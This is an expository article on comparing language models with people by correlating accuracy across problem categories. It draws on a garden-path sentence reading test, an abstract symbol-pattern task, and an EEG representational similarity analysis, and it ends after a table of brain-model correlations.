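# Do language models that match human accuracy make human errors? Correlating accuracy by category as a test of cognitive similarity

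## Why equal accuracy says little about how problems are solved

Researchers use a profile correlation to judge whether a language model and people fail on the same kinds of problem. They sort a test into groups of similar problems, measure the accuracy of the model and of a sample of people in each group, and correlate the two lists of numbers. If a model and a group of students both answer three quarters of a reasoning test correctly, their overall scores don't show whether they made mistakes on the same problems, let alone whether they reached their right answers in the same way. Whether a high correlation can settle either question is disputed.

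An *item* is a single problem, and a *category* is a group of items that share a structure. *Accuracy* is the share of items that a solver answers correctly, measured over a whole test unless stated otherwise. An *error profile* lists a solver's accuracy in each category. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) call this a "difficulty profile" in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*. A *strategy* is the procedure a solver uses to get from the problem to the answer.

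A reading test in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) provides an example of a human error profile. The test has seven categories, each a type of English sentence that readers tend to misunderstand. One item is the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the question whether the man hunted the deer. The correct answer is no, since the deer is what ran, but most readers first take it as what the man hunted and never fully abandon that reading. People saw the sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and had five seconds to answer. They scored 13.3% in this category, their lowest score and far below the 50% expected from guessing. In their best category they scored 41.7%. The scores in all seven categories make up the human error profile for the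 test.

### How researchers test a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on large collections of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts well which word or fragment of a word (a *token*) comes next. To test the model on an item, a researcher writes a *prompt*, a text that ends where the answer should begin. Amouyal and colleagues used *few-shot* prompts, which place several solved examples before the item. They kept all seven sentence types out of the examples so that the model could not learn from them how to handle those types. Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers, so they tested each item eight times, combining two versions of the general instructions with four orderings of the examples, and averaged the results.

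When the answer is a single word, a researcher can score the model from the probabilities it computes before it writes anything. At each step the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token it could produce next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i*, with logit *z_i*, is exp(*z_i*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*) over all tokens *j*. If "yes" has a logit of 2 and "no" a logit of 1, then, ignoring all other tokens, "yes" has a probability of about 73% and "no" about 27%. The researcher can mark the item as correct whenever the right answer has the higher probability, or can keep the probability itself as a graded score. The two methods can give very different scores. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 55% on every two-choice item scores 100% under the first method and 55% under the second.

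Many recent models also have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out working and use it to produce an answer. This mode can change a model's error profile as well as its average accuracy. Amouyal and colleagues could not switch thinking off in OpenAI's models, so they compared a low setting with a high one. The average accuracy of GPT-5, a model from 2025, rose from about 66% on the low setting to about 89% on the high one. Nearly all of the gain came from "garden path" sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong first interpretation. Accuracy on sentences like the one about the deer rose from 32% to 87%, while accuracy in the three categories without garden paths changed by at most one point. Alibaba's smallest Qwen model was about 26 points less accurate with thinking on. An error profile therefore describes a model only under a particular prompt and thinking mode.

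### Two solvers with the same score

Take two invented solvers and a test with four categories of equal size.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 100% | 90% | 70% | 40% | 75% |
| Solver B | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 75% |

A and B have the same overall accuracy, but each never fails in the category where the other fails most often. The correlation between their profiles across categories is about -0.90, on a scale from 1, for two lists that rise and fall together, to -1, for two lists that move in exactly opposite ways. The overall score would therefore be a poor guide for choosing between them for work that consists mostly of category 4 problems.

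Real models can also have the same overall accuracy but differ widely by category. In the reading test by Amouyal and colleagues, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (Gemma-4B) and a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek both averaged 38.6%. The Google model's accuracy ranged from 34% to 55% across categories, while the DeepSeek model's ranged from 7% to 74%. The DeepSeek model did worst on sentences such as "The policeman saw the lights were off", which tempt a reader to conclude that the policeman saw the lights. It did best on sentences with several negations, such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which taken literally means that one can ignore any head injury.

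Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* that two systems of equal accuracy can differ both in which items they miss and in what they answer when they miss them. An error profile, which lists accuracy by category, captures the first difference but not the second. For example, a picture of a car can be mislabeled in many ways, and calling it a truck seems a more human mistake than calling it a dog, but both mistakes lower the accuracy for cars by the same amount.

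### Outputs and strategies

It is even harder to infer from a solver's answers how it found them. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) treats a strategy as an algorithm and illustrates this difficulty with two standard methods for sorting a list. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one element, moves everything smaller in front of it and everything larger behind it, and then repeats this on each part. Both always return the same sorted list when given the same input, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

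Quicksort and Mergesort give different results once something makes them fail. Suppose each program has to sort 1,000 different numbers and must stop after 20,000 comparisons. If the list is well shuffled, both finish, Quicksort after around 11,000 comparisons and Mergesort after fewer than 9,000. If the list is already in order, Mergesort again needs fewer than 9,000, but a simple version of Quicksort that always picks the first element as its pivot needs 499,500, so it reaches the limit before it finishes. With shuffled and ordered lists as two categories, the two programs have different error profiles. Any attempt to infer strategies from errors relies on this reasoning. Each procedure has its own weak points, and its failures under strain tend to occur there.

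Different errors are much stronger evidence of different strategies than similar errors are of a shared one. Geirhos and colleagues hold that similar errors are a necessary but not a sufficient condition for a shared strategy. Two solvers with the same errors may use different procedures that fail in the same places, as two different sorting programs would if neither could handle a list longer than the computer's memory. Similar errors are a necessary condition only if the errors come from the procedure. Two clerks who add columns of figures by the same method but occasionally slip at random will get different sums wrong.

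Very high accuracy leaves few errors to compare. If two solvers each score 98% on the same test, they can differ in correctness on at most 4% of the items, and they reach that limit only if they miss none of the same items. At 75% each, the limit is 50%. High accuracy also flattens the error profiles. On a test of 100 items in four equal categories, a solver that scores 98% makes only two errors, so no category can fall below 92%, and one lucky guess moves a category by four points. When accuracy is near the level of guessing, there are many errors, but they fall at random.

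Geirhos and colleagues therefore require accuracy that is neither perfect nor at chance. They compared people with image-recognition networks, and on ordinary photographs both were right about 96% of the time. To get enough errors to compare, they used altered pictures. On silhouettes, objects filled in with solid black, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. The reading test uses garden path sentences for the same purpose, with uneven success. GPT-5 scored 98% and 100% in two of the seven categories even with little thinking, which leaves almost no errors to compare in those two.

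### Molar and molecular psychophysics

In a 1964 paper on how consistently listeners detect sounds, the psychologist David Green distinguished two kinds of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. He called it "molar" when it predicts averages and "molecular" when it predicts the response to each single stimulus. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Green thought the molecular kind should be the goal and had little use for averages over many people. He also predicted that accuracy would stop being a good criterion for comparing models of perception once the models became more advanced. Computer vision reached that point half a century later. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, report that the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012 had an error rate of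 16.4%, and that the best networks later brought it below 1%. They consider predicting human responses to individual images a much stricter requirement than matching human accuracy.

Hearing researchers still use the molecular approach, and *Why Do Forward Maskers Affect Auditory Intensity Discrimination?* (Oberfeld, Stahn and Kuta, 2014) shows what it can add. Listeners heard two short tones and had to tell which was louder. When a loud irrelevant tone, a "masker", came a tenth of a second before each of them, performance dropped sharply. This drop has at least two possible explanations. The masker might make the ear's record of the next tone less precise, or its loudness might influence the listener's judgment. To test these, the experimenters varied the loudness of every masker slightly and at random, then related that variation to each answer their seven listeners gave. Most listeners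 tended to choose the interval with the louder masker, and the maskers reduced precision only a little. Listeners who gave the maskers more weight were more impaired, and differences in this weight accounted for 72% of the variation in impairment. Average scores could not have revealed any of this. But the experimenters could not tell from this analysis alone whether a masker changed how loud the next tone seemed or entered the decision separately. To investigate that, they also had to move the maskers to the other side of the head.

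An error profile is still molar by Green's standard, because each of its averages pools many items and, on the human side, many people. If two solvers each get seven of a category's ten items right, their profiles agree perfectly on that category, even if they missed none of the same items. Measures of *error consistency* detect such disagreement by comparing solvers item by item. An error profile requires less data, since a researcher needs only a reasonable number of answers per category. Well-chosen categories also correspond to something that a theory of reasoning addresses.

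### Why the question arises for language models

When programs did much worse than people on tests of reasoning, their scores alone were enough to show that they were not solving the problems as people do. Pinier and colleagues note that language models now match or exceed human performance on selected tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics, so a score alone can no longer show this. In their own experiment, on completing abstract patterns, the three largest models scored between 75.00% and 81.75%, against a human average of 82.66%, but ranking the models by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by how similar their error profiles were to the human one. On the hard sentences of Amouyal and colleagues, people averaged 28.3% and the models mostly did better. A higher score on such sentences can mean less human-like behaviour, as when a model answers every question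 correctly in a category where people score 37%.

The training material makes the results harder to interpret. Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, which contains their conclusions, explanations and many of their mistakes. This gives some reason to expect models to make errors like ours. But a model might reproduce a typical human error because it is common in writing, without going through the process that leads people to make it. An image-recognition network that learns from labelled photographs has far less opportunity to copy human errors in this way.

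Whether a model makes human errors matters to anyone who wants to use it in place of people, for instance to try out a psychological experiment before recruiting participants. It also affects how to interpret test scores. When a student does well in an exam, a teacher infers a good deal about how the student would do on other problems, because the teacher knows roughly which problems people find harder. The same score from a model supports the same inference only if the order of difficulty is roughly the same for the model as for people.

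## Turning accuracy by category into a similarity score

Each step of computing a profile correlation, from sorting items into categories to scoring the answers, involves choices that can change the result. We can measure how much using the reading test by Amouyal and colleagues, who published accuracies by sentence type for people and 31 models. They reported some of the correlations below themselves. The rest are calculated from their published accuracies, which they rounded to whole percentages for the models.

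### Choosing the categories

A useful category contains items that are hard for the same reason. Amouyal and colleagues took their seven sentence types from research on how people read. Four are garden path sentences. The sentence about the deer is an example of the first type ("subject/object"), and the sentence about the policeman and the lights is an example of the second ("object/clause"). The third ("noun/verb") includes sentences like "The complex houses married soldiers", in which "houses" is a verb rather than a noun. The fourth, the reduced relative, leaves out the words that would mark part of the sentence as a description. In "The chef hired last month worked overtime", somebody hired the chef, but readers tend to take "hired" as the main verb and conclude that the chef hired someone.

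The remaining three types are difficult for other reasons. A double centre-embedded sentence has a clause inside a clause inside a clause, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." This means that a man sat, a teacher had called him, and a student liked that teacher. The reader has to keep three nouns in mind before reaching the first verb, though there is no tempting wrong reading to discard. "Depth charge" sentences contain several negations, like the one about head injuries. "Interference" sentences contain two similar nouns that readers mix up, such as a banker and a barber.

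Each hard sentence has an easier partner with the same question. For the chef sentence, the partner is "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime." Comparing the two versions helps to show whether the sentence structure causes the errors. For the deer sentences, the structure seems to explain only a small part of them. People correctly answered only 19.1% of the questions about easy versions such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", against 13.3% for the hard versions. Most readers apparently assume in both versions that the man was hunting the deer. A low score in a category therefore doesn't prove that people had trouble with the feature that defines it.

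The correlation also depends on how the researcher divides up the items. Over all seven types, the correlation between the human profile and that of GPT-5 on its low thinking setting is about 0.67. If the four garden path types are merged into one category, using the mean of their accuracies, the correlation over the resulting four categories is about 0.85, even though the underlying answers are the same. Both divisions are defensible, so it is safer to choose one before seeing the results.

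### Averaging over people

The test has 269 hard sentences and 269 easy ones. Ten people answered the question about each sentence, for a total of 5,380 responses. The items and human answers for the subject/object sentences come from an earlier study by the same authors, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*. Most of the hard types have 40 sentences and 400 human answers, while interference has 24 sentences and 240 answers.

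Every participant saw two practice items, then one sentence and one question. This prevents fatigue and keeps people from learning to handle a sentence type through repetition. But because no participant has an individual error profile, the human profile is an average across participants and may not resemble any of them. Suppose that half of a group always succeeds in category 1 and always fails in category 2, while the other half does the reverse. The group's profile is flat at 50%, and a model that guesses would match it exactly. To detect such a mixture, researchers need several answers per person in each category.

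### Scoring the model

A model's accuracy in a category can be measured from the answers it writes or from the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. With written answers, someone has to decide which are correct, which can be hard. Dentella and colleagues (2024) tested models on short puzzles, one of which states that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice and then asks whether Mary was kissed. The intended answer is no, though a reader might reasonably suppose that one of them kissed her back. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, had two people re-mark the models' longer answers and concluded that the original marking was wrong or ungenerous for 25% of them.

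Probabilities avoid this problem and can reveal differences that right-or-wrong scoring hides. Goldberg and her co-authors found that Llama-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, gave the intended answer a higher probability than the alternative on every puzzle. Its accuracy is therefore 100% in every category under right-or-wrong scoring, and its correlation with human accuracy is undefined because the formula would require dividing by zero. Its probabilities still varied, however. The model was less certain about puzzles involving actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting, and people also made more errors on those puzzles.

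However, the probabilities may not match what a model writes. Many studies look only at the first token of the answer, for instance comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B". *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that this method badly misrepresents the written answers of instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The mismatch is a particular concern on sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to choose. It is probably smaller in the reading test, whose prompts end with "My answer is:" after several examples in that format.

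*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five scoring methods on the same items, which tested four models' understanding of non-literal language in seven categories, including irony, metaphor and deceit. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, written answers gave the highest accuracy in some categories, the probability of the answer's full text in others, and the probability of its label in still others. The choice of method therefore changed the model's pattern of accuracy across categories as well as its average accuracy. The models were small or are now old, and the method mattered less for the better ones.

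A model can also choose an option because of its position. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences in six grammatical categories. Only one sentence in each pair follows the standard language. Each model had to give the letter of the correct sentence, then do so again with the two sentences swapped. Ten models chose the same letter both times on more than 95% of the pairs, so their choices hardly depended on the sentences.

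The averages over all 19 models don't show this. Babarytskyi and his co-authors also scored the models by checking which of the two sentences each model gave the higher probability, instead of asking a question. Both methods put the six categories in the same order of difficulty, although accuracy ranged from 15% to 95% with sentence probabilities and only from 33% to 84% with questions. A group of models can therefore have a plausible average profile even if most of them individually answer by position. Asking every question in both orders is an easy way to expose the problem.

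Researchers who compare sentence probabilities must also choose whether to adjust for length. Each additional token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities. In the hardest Ukrainian category, forms of address, the correct form is on average about half a token longer than the incorrect one. When the researchers divided each sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens, accuracy in that category rose from 15% to 32%, while accuracy in the easiest category fell from 95% to 89%. No method is clearly best for every model, and a profile correlation is more convincing if it holds under at least two methods.

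### Pearson correlation

The usual way to compare the two lists is the Pearson correlation. Write *h_k* for human accuracy in category *k*, *m_k* for the model's accuracy in the same category, and *h̄* and *m̄* for the means of the two lists. Then

r = Σ(h_k − h̄)(m_k − m̄) / √[Σ(h_k − h̄)² × Σ(m_k − m̄)²]

where Σ stands for a sum over all categories. A category adds to the numerator if it is easier than average for both people and the model, or harder than average for both. It subtracts from the numerator if it is easier than average for one and harder for the other. The denominator keeps the result between -1 and 1. For people and GPT-5, the calculation runs as follows.

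| Sentence type | People (%) | GPT-5 (%) | People, minus mean | GPT-5, minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object | 13.3 | 32 | -15.3 | -34.9 | 534 |
| Noun/verb | 18.5 | 45 | -10.1 | -21.9 | 221 |
| Depth charge | 28.0 | 83 | -0.6 | 16.1 | -10 |
| Object/clause | 29.7 | 45 | 1.1 | -21.9 | -23 |
| Double centre-embedded | 32.3 | 98 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 114 |
| Interference | 36.9 | 100 | 8.3 | 33.1 | 274 |
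| Reduced relative | 41.7 | 65 | 13.1 | -1.9 | -24 |

The products add up to 1,086 and the square root in the denominator is about 1,632, so the correlation is 0.67. Nearly half of that sum of products comes from the subject/object sentences, which are the hardest type for both people and GPT-5.

The correlation between people and GPT-5 is about 0.93 within the four garden path types and about 0.91 within the other three, though the margins of error are very wide with so few types in each group. The correlation over all seven is lower because GPT-5 does much worse on garden path sentences than on the rest. It averages 46.8% on them and 93.7% on the others, a gap of 47 points, while people average 25.8% and 32.4%, a gap of less than seven. Amouyal and colleagues identify this as the main reason models and people rank the sentence types differently.

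DeepSeek-14B and Gemma-4B, which share a reported average of 38.6%, correlate with the human profile at about 0.35 and -0.12. (The plain means of their seven accuracies are 39.6% and 38.4%; the paper's averages differ from such means by up to 1.6 points.) DeepSeek-14B's correlation is positive because it does badly on the two types people find hardest, but it also scores only 25% on reduced relatives, the easiest type for people. Gemma-4B scores 55% on depth charge and between 34% and 38% on the other six types, so its accuracy on those six varies too little to match the human pattern closely.

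### What a Pearson correlation leaves out

A Pearson correlation measures how closely the categories fall along a straight line in a plot of the model's accuracy against human accuracy. It doesn't depend on the line's height or how steeply it rises. A model that scored exactly 50 points above people in every category would have a correlation of 1 with them, and so would a model that scored exactly half as high as people in every category.

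Similarity in accuracy and similarity in profile can therefore rank models in opposite orders. Gemma-4B's accuracy differs from human accuracy by an average of 12.5 points per category, compared with 38 points for GPT-5, but GPT-5 has the far higher correlation. Amouyal and colleagues also report these distances. Averaged over all 31 models, they are 17 points for garden path sentences and between 33 and 37 points for each of the other types. Amouyal and colleagues describe the models as more similar to people on garden path sentences, and explain that this is because the models do worse on them.

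In *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, Rudvik and Månsson (2018) examined how medical researchers compare cheap blood tests with an expensive reference method. They warn that a few unusual values can change a Pearson correlation severely, and that a wider range of values generally raises it. Both effects matter for error profiles. Suppose the reading test had an eighth category of very simple sentences, on which people and Gemma-4B both scored 95%. The correlation between them would rise from -0.12 to 0.87, even though their scores on the seven difficult types stayed the same. Almost any competent model scores higher on easy questions than on hard ones, so a test that mixes the two will tend to produce high correlations.

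### Spearman correlation

The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the categories. The researcher replaces each accuracy with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to *n* for the highest, and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Categories with equal accuracy share the average of their ranks. If there are no ties, a shorter formula gives the same result:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd_k² / [n(n² − 1)]

where *d_k* is the difference between the two ranks of category *k*. Among the 31 models, OpenAI's o4-mini has the highest Spearman correlation with people, at 0.929. It ranks the seven types as people do, except that it reverses two neighbouring pairs. Four categories are therefore out of place by one rank each, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/336.

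Rudvik and Månsson explain the difference between the two measures with simulated data. A curve that always rises has a Spearman correlation of 1, but its Pearson correlation can be lower (0.78 in one of their examples). This makes Spearman better suited to error profiles. As a model improves, its scores in the easier categories bunch together near 100%, so the relationship curves even if the order of difficulty stays the same. It is also less sensitive to extreme values. Adding the invented easy category would change Gemma-4B's Spearman correlation only from about -0.59 to -0.05.

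However, the Spearman correlation treats a change of order the same whether the gap is large or trivial. In one of the two pairs that o4-mini reverses, people scored 28.0% on depth charge sentences and 29.7% on object/clause sentences, while o4-mini scored 57% and 56%, so the reversal could easily be an accident. In the other, people scored 36.9% on interference sentences and 41.7% on reduced relatives, while o4-mini scored 99% and 82%, which is a much clearer disagreement. Both reversals lower the Spearman correlation by the same amount. The Pearson correlation between o4-mini and people is about 0.89.

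### Model size and thinking mode

Amouyal and colleagues found that models' rank correlations with people generally rose with the number of parameters. The trend was clearest in Alibaba's Qwen models when they were run without thinking.

| Qwen model | Mean accuracy (%) | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.9 | 0.16 |
| 1.7 billion | 39.7 | 0.29 |
| 4 billion | 34.7 | 0.43 |
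| 8 billion | 48.6 | 0.46 |
| 14 billion | 46.7 | 0.50 |
| 32 billion | 44.3 | 0.79 |

The largest of these models is slightly less accurate than the smallest, but its order of difficulty is much closer to the human one, so rising accuracy doesn't explain the rising correlation in this family. Other families are less regular. The authors note that the DeepSeek models without thinking are an exception, and in Meta's Llama family, the 11-billion-parameter base model has a higher rank correlation (0.68) than the 90-billion-parameter one (0.46).

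Thinking mode can raise a model's accuracy on some sentence types and lower it on others. It raised DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on double centre-embedded sentences by 61 points and lowered it on the other six types by 12 to 30 points. It lowered Qwen-8B's accuracy on subject/object sentences by 27 points and raised it on interference sentences by 23. The effect on the correlation also varies by model. Thinking raised the Spearman correlation from 0.79 to 0.86 for the largest Qwen model, but the higher thinking setting lowered it from 0.93 to about 0.85 for o4-mini.

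A model's correlation with people can stay almost the same even when its accuracies change a lot, as GPT-5 shows. Its accuracies range from 32% to 100% on the low setting and from 81% to 99% on the high setting. Most of its errors disappear on the high setting, yet its Pearson correlation with people only rises from 0.67 to 0.69. Because of the cost, the authors ran each model with thinking only once, instead of with eight prompts, so small differences between the settings may be due to chance.

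### Hard sentences and their easy partners

People do worse on the hard version of a sentence than on the easy one, so a simpler comparison is to check whether a model does too. Amouyal and colleagues found that models usually did, except when they were too weak or too strong. The smallest Qwen model scored 51% on both versions of the depth charge sentences, and GPT-5 scored 100% on both versions of the interference sentences. They describe a "sweet spot" between these extremes where models show the human gap, and its position depends on the sentence type.

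A rule that allows for failures by both weak and strong models is hard to refute, so the authors counted violations, which are models that lack the human gap even though a smaller and a larger model of the same family both show it. They found at most two violations in each of six of the seven types. Subject/object sentences produced more, which the authors attribute to the small human gap of about six points. On these sentences, GPT-5 on its low setting also scored only 32% on the hard versions and 27% on the easy ones, which is too low to call the model too strong for the task. Like people, it may be drawing a plausible conclusion about the man and the deer that has little to do with sentence structure.

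Agreement about which of two conditions is harder is weak evidence of similarity, since a model could agree with people half the time by chance. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with data from the original human experiments. In one, the n-back task, participants go through a sequence of items and respond whenever the current item is the same as the one a fixed number of steps earlier. "Lures" are items that appeared recently, but at the wrong distance. Both people and models responded wrongly to lures more often than to ordinary non-matching items, but the models responded to the ordinary items far more often than people did.

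### Unequal conditions

People and models answered the same questions in the reading test, but under different conditions. People saw the words flash by one at a time, could not go back, and had five seconds to answer each question before it counted as an error. The models had the whole sentence and some solved examples available while they computed their answers, with no time limit.

Goldberg and colleagues measured how much being able to reread the statement affects accuracy, using the puzzles about kissing and greeting. Half of their 120 participants saw the statement and the question on the same page and answered 85.2% correctly. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared and answered 73.0% correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81%, so whether it did better or worse than people depends on which group it is compared with.

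A difference of this kind would not affect a Pearson correlation if it lowered human accuracy by the same number of points in every category, but that seems unlikely. In the puzzle experiment, the estimated penalty for actions that people usually return was larger among participants who could reread than among those who couldn't (coefficients of -1.67 and -1.0), although the difference between the two was not tested. In the reading test, vanishing words probably do the most harm on double centre-embedded sentences, since the reader must remember who did what to whom. People scored 32.3% on these and GPT-5 scored 98%. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models do well on such sentences because they have a larger working memory than people, and that garden path sentences remain hard for them because they require discarding a wrong interpretation. But people who can see a sentence while they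 answer need much less memory. Their scores on the three types without garden paths might then rise more than their scores on the other four, which would bring the human profile closer to that of GPT-5. Repeating the human experiment with the whole sentence left on the screen would show how much of the mismatch comes from the vanishing words.

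## A direct test with eight abstract patterns

The reading test uses ordinary English, which is common in the models' training text. Pinier and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, instead used sequences of arbitrary symbols, where the main difficulty is finding a rule. They also recorded participants' brain activity, so they could compare people and models on accuracy, error profiles and internal activity. They posted the study in August 2025 and have since revised it heavily. The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

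### The task

Each item is a row of eight icons, with a question mark in place of the last one. The solver picks the missing icon from four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The 400 items are divided into eight categories of 50, one for each pattern. Items in a category follow the same pattern but use different icons.

| Pattern | Rule | Different icons | Identical neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
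| AAABAAAB | Group of four, repeated | 2 | 4 |
| ABBAABBA | Group of four, repeated | 2 | 3 |
| ABBCABBC | Group of four, repeated | 3 | 2 |
| ABCAABCA | Group of four, repeated | 3 | 1 |
| ABABCDCD | Pair repeated, then a new pair repeated | 4 | 0 |
| ABBACDDC | Mirrored group, then another with new icons | 4 | 2 |
| ABCDDCBA | Four icons, then the same four in reverse | 4 | 1 |
| ABCDEEDC | Five icons, then a reversal that stops early | 5 | 1 |

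Twenty-five adults completed up to five sessions of 80 items each. Five withdrew early, but the researchers kept their data. The icons first appeared one at a time for 600 milliseconds each, in random order but in their proper places, and the four options followed in the same way. Then the whole problem stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key or 12 seconds had passed. Unlike the readers in the sentence experiment, these participants could look back and forth while they worked out the answer.

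The models received words instead of icons. One item reads "star star star guitar star star star ?", with truck, star, cube and guitar as the options, and the answer is guitar. Each prompt contained one simpler solved example and an instruction to give only the model's choice. The models had no memory of earlier items, whereas a participant who finished the experiment saw each pattern 50 times and could learn it.

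All eight models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and inspect the numbers they compute. Three have about 70 billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further to imitate another model's written reasoning. The other five, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, are Microsoft's Phi-4, three of Google's Gemma-2 models and a small Llama. All eight are old by late-2026 standards.

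### Accuracy and error profiles

People averaged 82.66% accuracy. The three largest models came close, and the other five stayed below 40%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B in the table comes from *Moderate evidence for large language models reflecting human neurocognition during abstract reasoning* (Pinier, Stevenson and Nunez, 2025), an earlier conference report on the same experiment.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Profile correlation with people |
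|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.75 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.50 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.00 | 0.75 |
| Phi-4 | 32.00 | 0.78 |

Llama-3.3-70B, the model closest to people in accuracy, has the lowest profile correlation of these four, and the least accurate model has the highest. A researcher who chose a stand-in for human participants by accuracy would pick Llama-3.3-70B, which would roughly match people's overall score but poorly predict which patterns they find hard.

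Phi-4 would also be a strange choice, because it fails on two thirds of the items. Its high correlation means it tends to do better on the patterns people find easier. Given the two averages, a participant would be right and Phi-4 wrong in at least half of all cases, and the Pearson correlation does not reflect this gap. All of these correlations also have wide margins of error because there are only eight categories.

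Both people and models did worst on ABCDEEDC. Pinier, Stevenson and Nunez (2024) report in *Are LLMs tools to understand human neurocognition during abstract reasoning?* that 60 people in an online pilot scored above 90% on AAABAAAB but only 53.69% on ABCDEEDC. If the gap was similar in the main experiment, this one pattern may be a large part of why the correlations were high, because failing on it would be enough to make a model's results resemble people's.

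The smallest models did worse than guessing. Mean accuracy over all eight models was 40.59%, which implies that the three Gemma models and the small Llama averaged about 14%. Presumably they chose particular wrong options too often or gave answers that were not among the four options.

Llama-3.3-70B and its DeepSeek relative share the same architecture and size, so the difference between them may come from training. In the first version of the study, Pinier and colleagues suggested that training a model to reason step by step might make its errors more human while slightly reducing its accuracy. One pair of models is weak evidence for this, and Qwen2.5-72B matches the human profile equally well without DeepSeek's training.

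### Comparing a model's activity with a brain's

Similar error profiles can come from different internal processes, so the researchers also compared the models' internal activity with the participants' brain activity. A model's internal numbers and a brain's voltages have no common unit, and nobody knows which number in the model should correspond to which electrode. *Representational similarity analysis*, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain in *Representational geometry*, avoids both problems. Researchers measure how differently each system responds to the two stimuli in every pair, then correlate the two systems' sets of differences.

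The differences go into a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, by Nili and colleagues, describes as a square table with the same stimuli along both sides. The diagonal is zero, and every other cell holds the dissimilarity between the responses to two stimuli. Eight patterns form 28 pairs, so each matrix here contains 28 separate values.

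A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, or *activations*, for every token. For each item, Pinier and colleagues joined the activations for the words of the sequence into one long list. They then averaged the lists of the 50 items that share a pattern to get one list for each of the eight patterns. They defined the dissimilarity between two patterns as one minus the Pearson correlation between their lists.

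For each model, they used the layer that best separated the patterns, because choosing the layer that best matched the brain would have inflated the result. To find it, they built a matrix over all 400 items for every layer and correlated it with an ideal matrix, which has 0 for two items of the same pattern and 1 for two items of different patterns. The best layers were on average about halfway through the models, and their correlation with the ideal matrix averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.03. More accurate models tended to separate the patterns slightly better, but the differences were tiny compared with the differences in accuracy. Even the models that scored below chance had middle layers that distinguished the patterns well, so they apparently failed to turn this information into correct answers.

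The researchers recorded human participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltages on the scalp, using 64 electrodes and an eye tracker to follow each participant's gaze. Whenever the gaze settled on an icon in the sequence, the researchers extracted the next 600 milliseconds of EEG. The average of these segments within an item is a *fixation-related potential*. They also averaged across neighbouring electrodes, so each item yielded one curve of voltage over time for each region of the scalp. They then averaged the curves for each pattern and computed dissimilarities as they had for the models, which gave one matrix per session. Finally, they averaged the matrices across each person's sessions, then across people.

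Finally, they correlated the 28 values in a model's matrix with the 28 in the human matrix. Suppose that for three pairs of patterns, a model's dissimilarities are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and the brain's are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.11. The brain's values are much smaller, but in both sets the first pair is the most alike and the second is the least, and the correlation is almost 1.

### The brain results

Pinier and colleagues expected the best match over the front of the head, because brain-damage and brain-imaging studies link the frontal cortex to forming abstract rules. In this part of the study, which included 24 of the participants, the correlation over the 17 frontal electrodes averaged 0.609 across the eight models.

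To see whether chance could explain this, they recomputed the match for all 40,320 possible orders of the eight pattern labels in the human matrix. Only 1% of the orders gave a match at least as good as the true one (p = 0.010).

They repeated the comparison with EEG from two other periods, the 600 milliseconds before the participant pressed a key and the 600 milliseconds before the item began.

| EEG segment | Frontal electrodes | Mean of five regions | Lowest region | Highest region |
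|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each fixation | 0.609 | 0.439 | 0.270 (temporal) | 0.609 (frontal) |
| Before the key press | 0.162 | 0.192 | -0.018 (parietal) | 0.380 (temporal) |
| Before the item | 0.024 | 0.053 | -0.214 (occipital) | 0.459 (temporal) |

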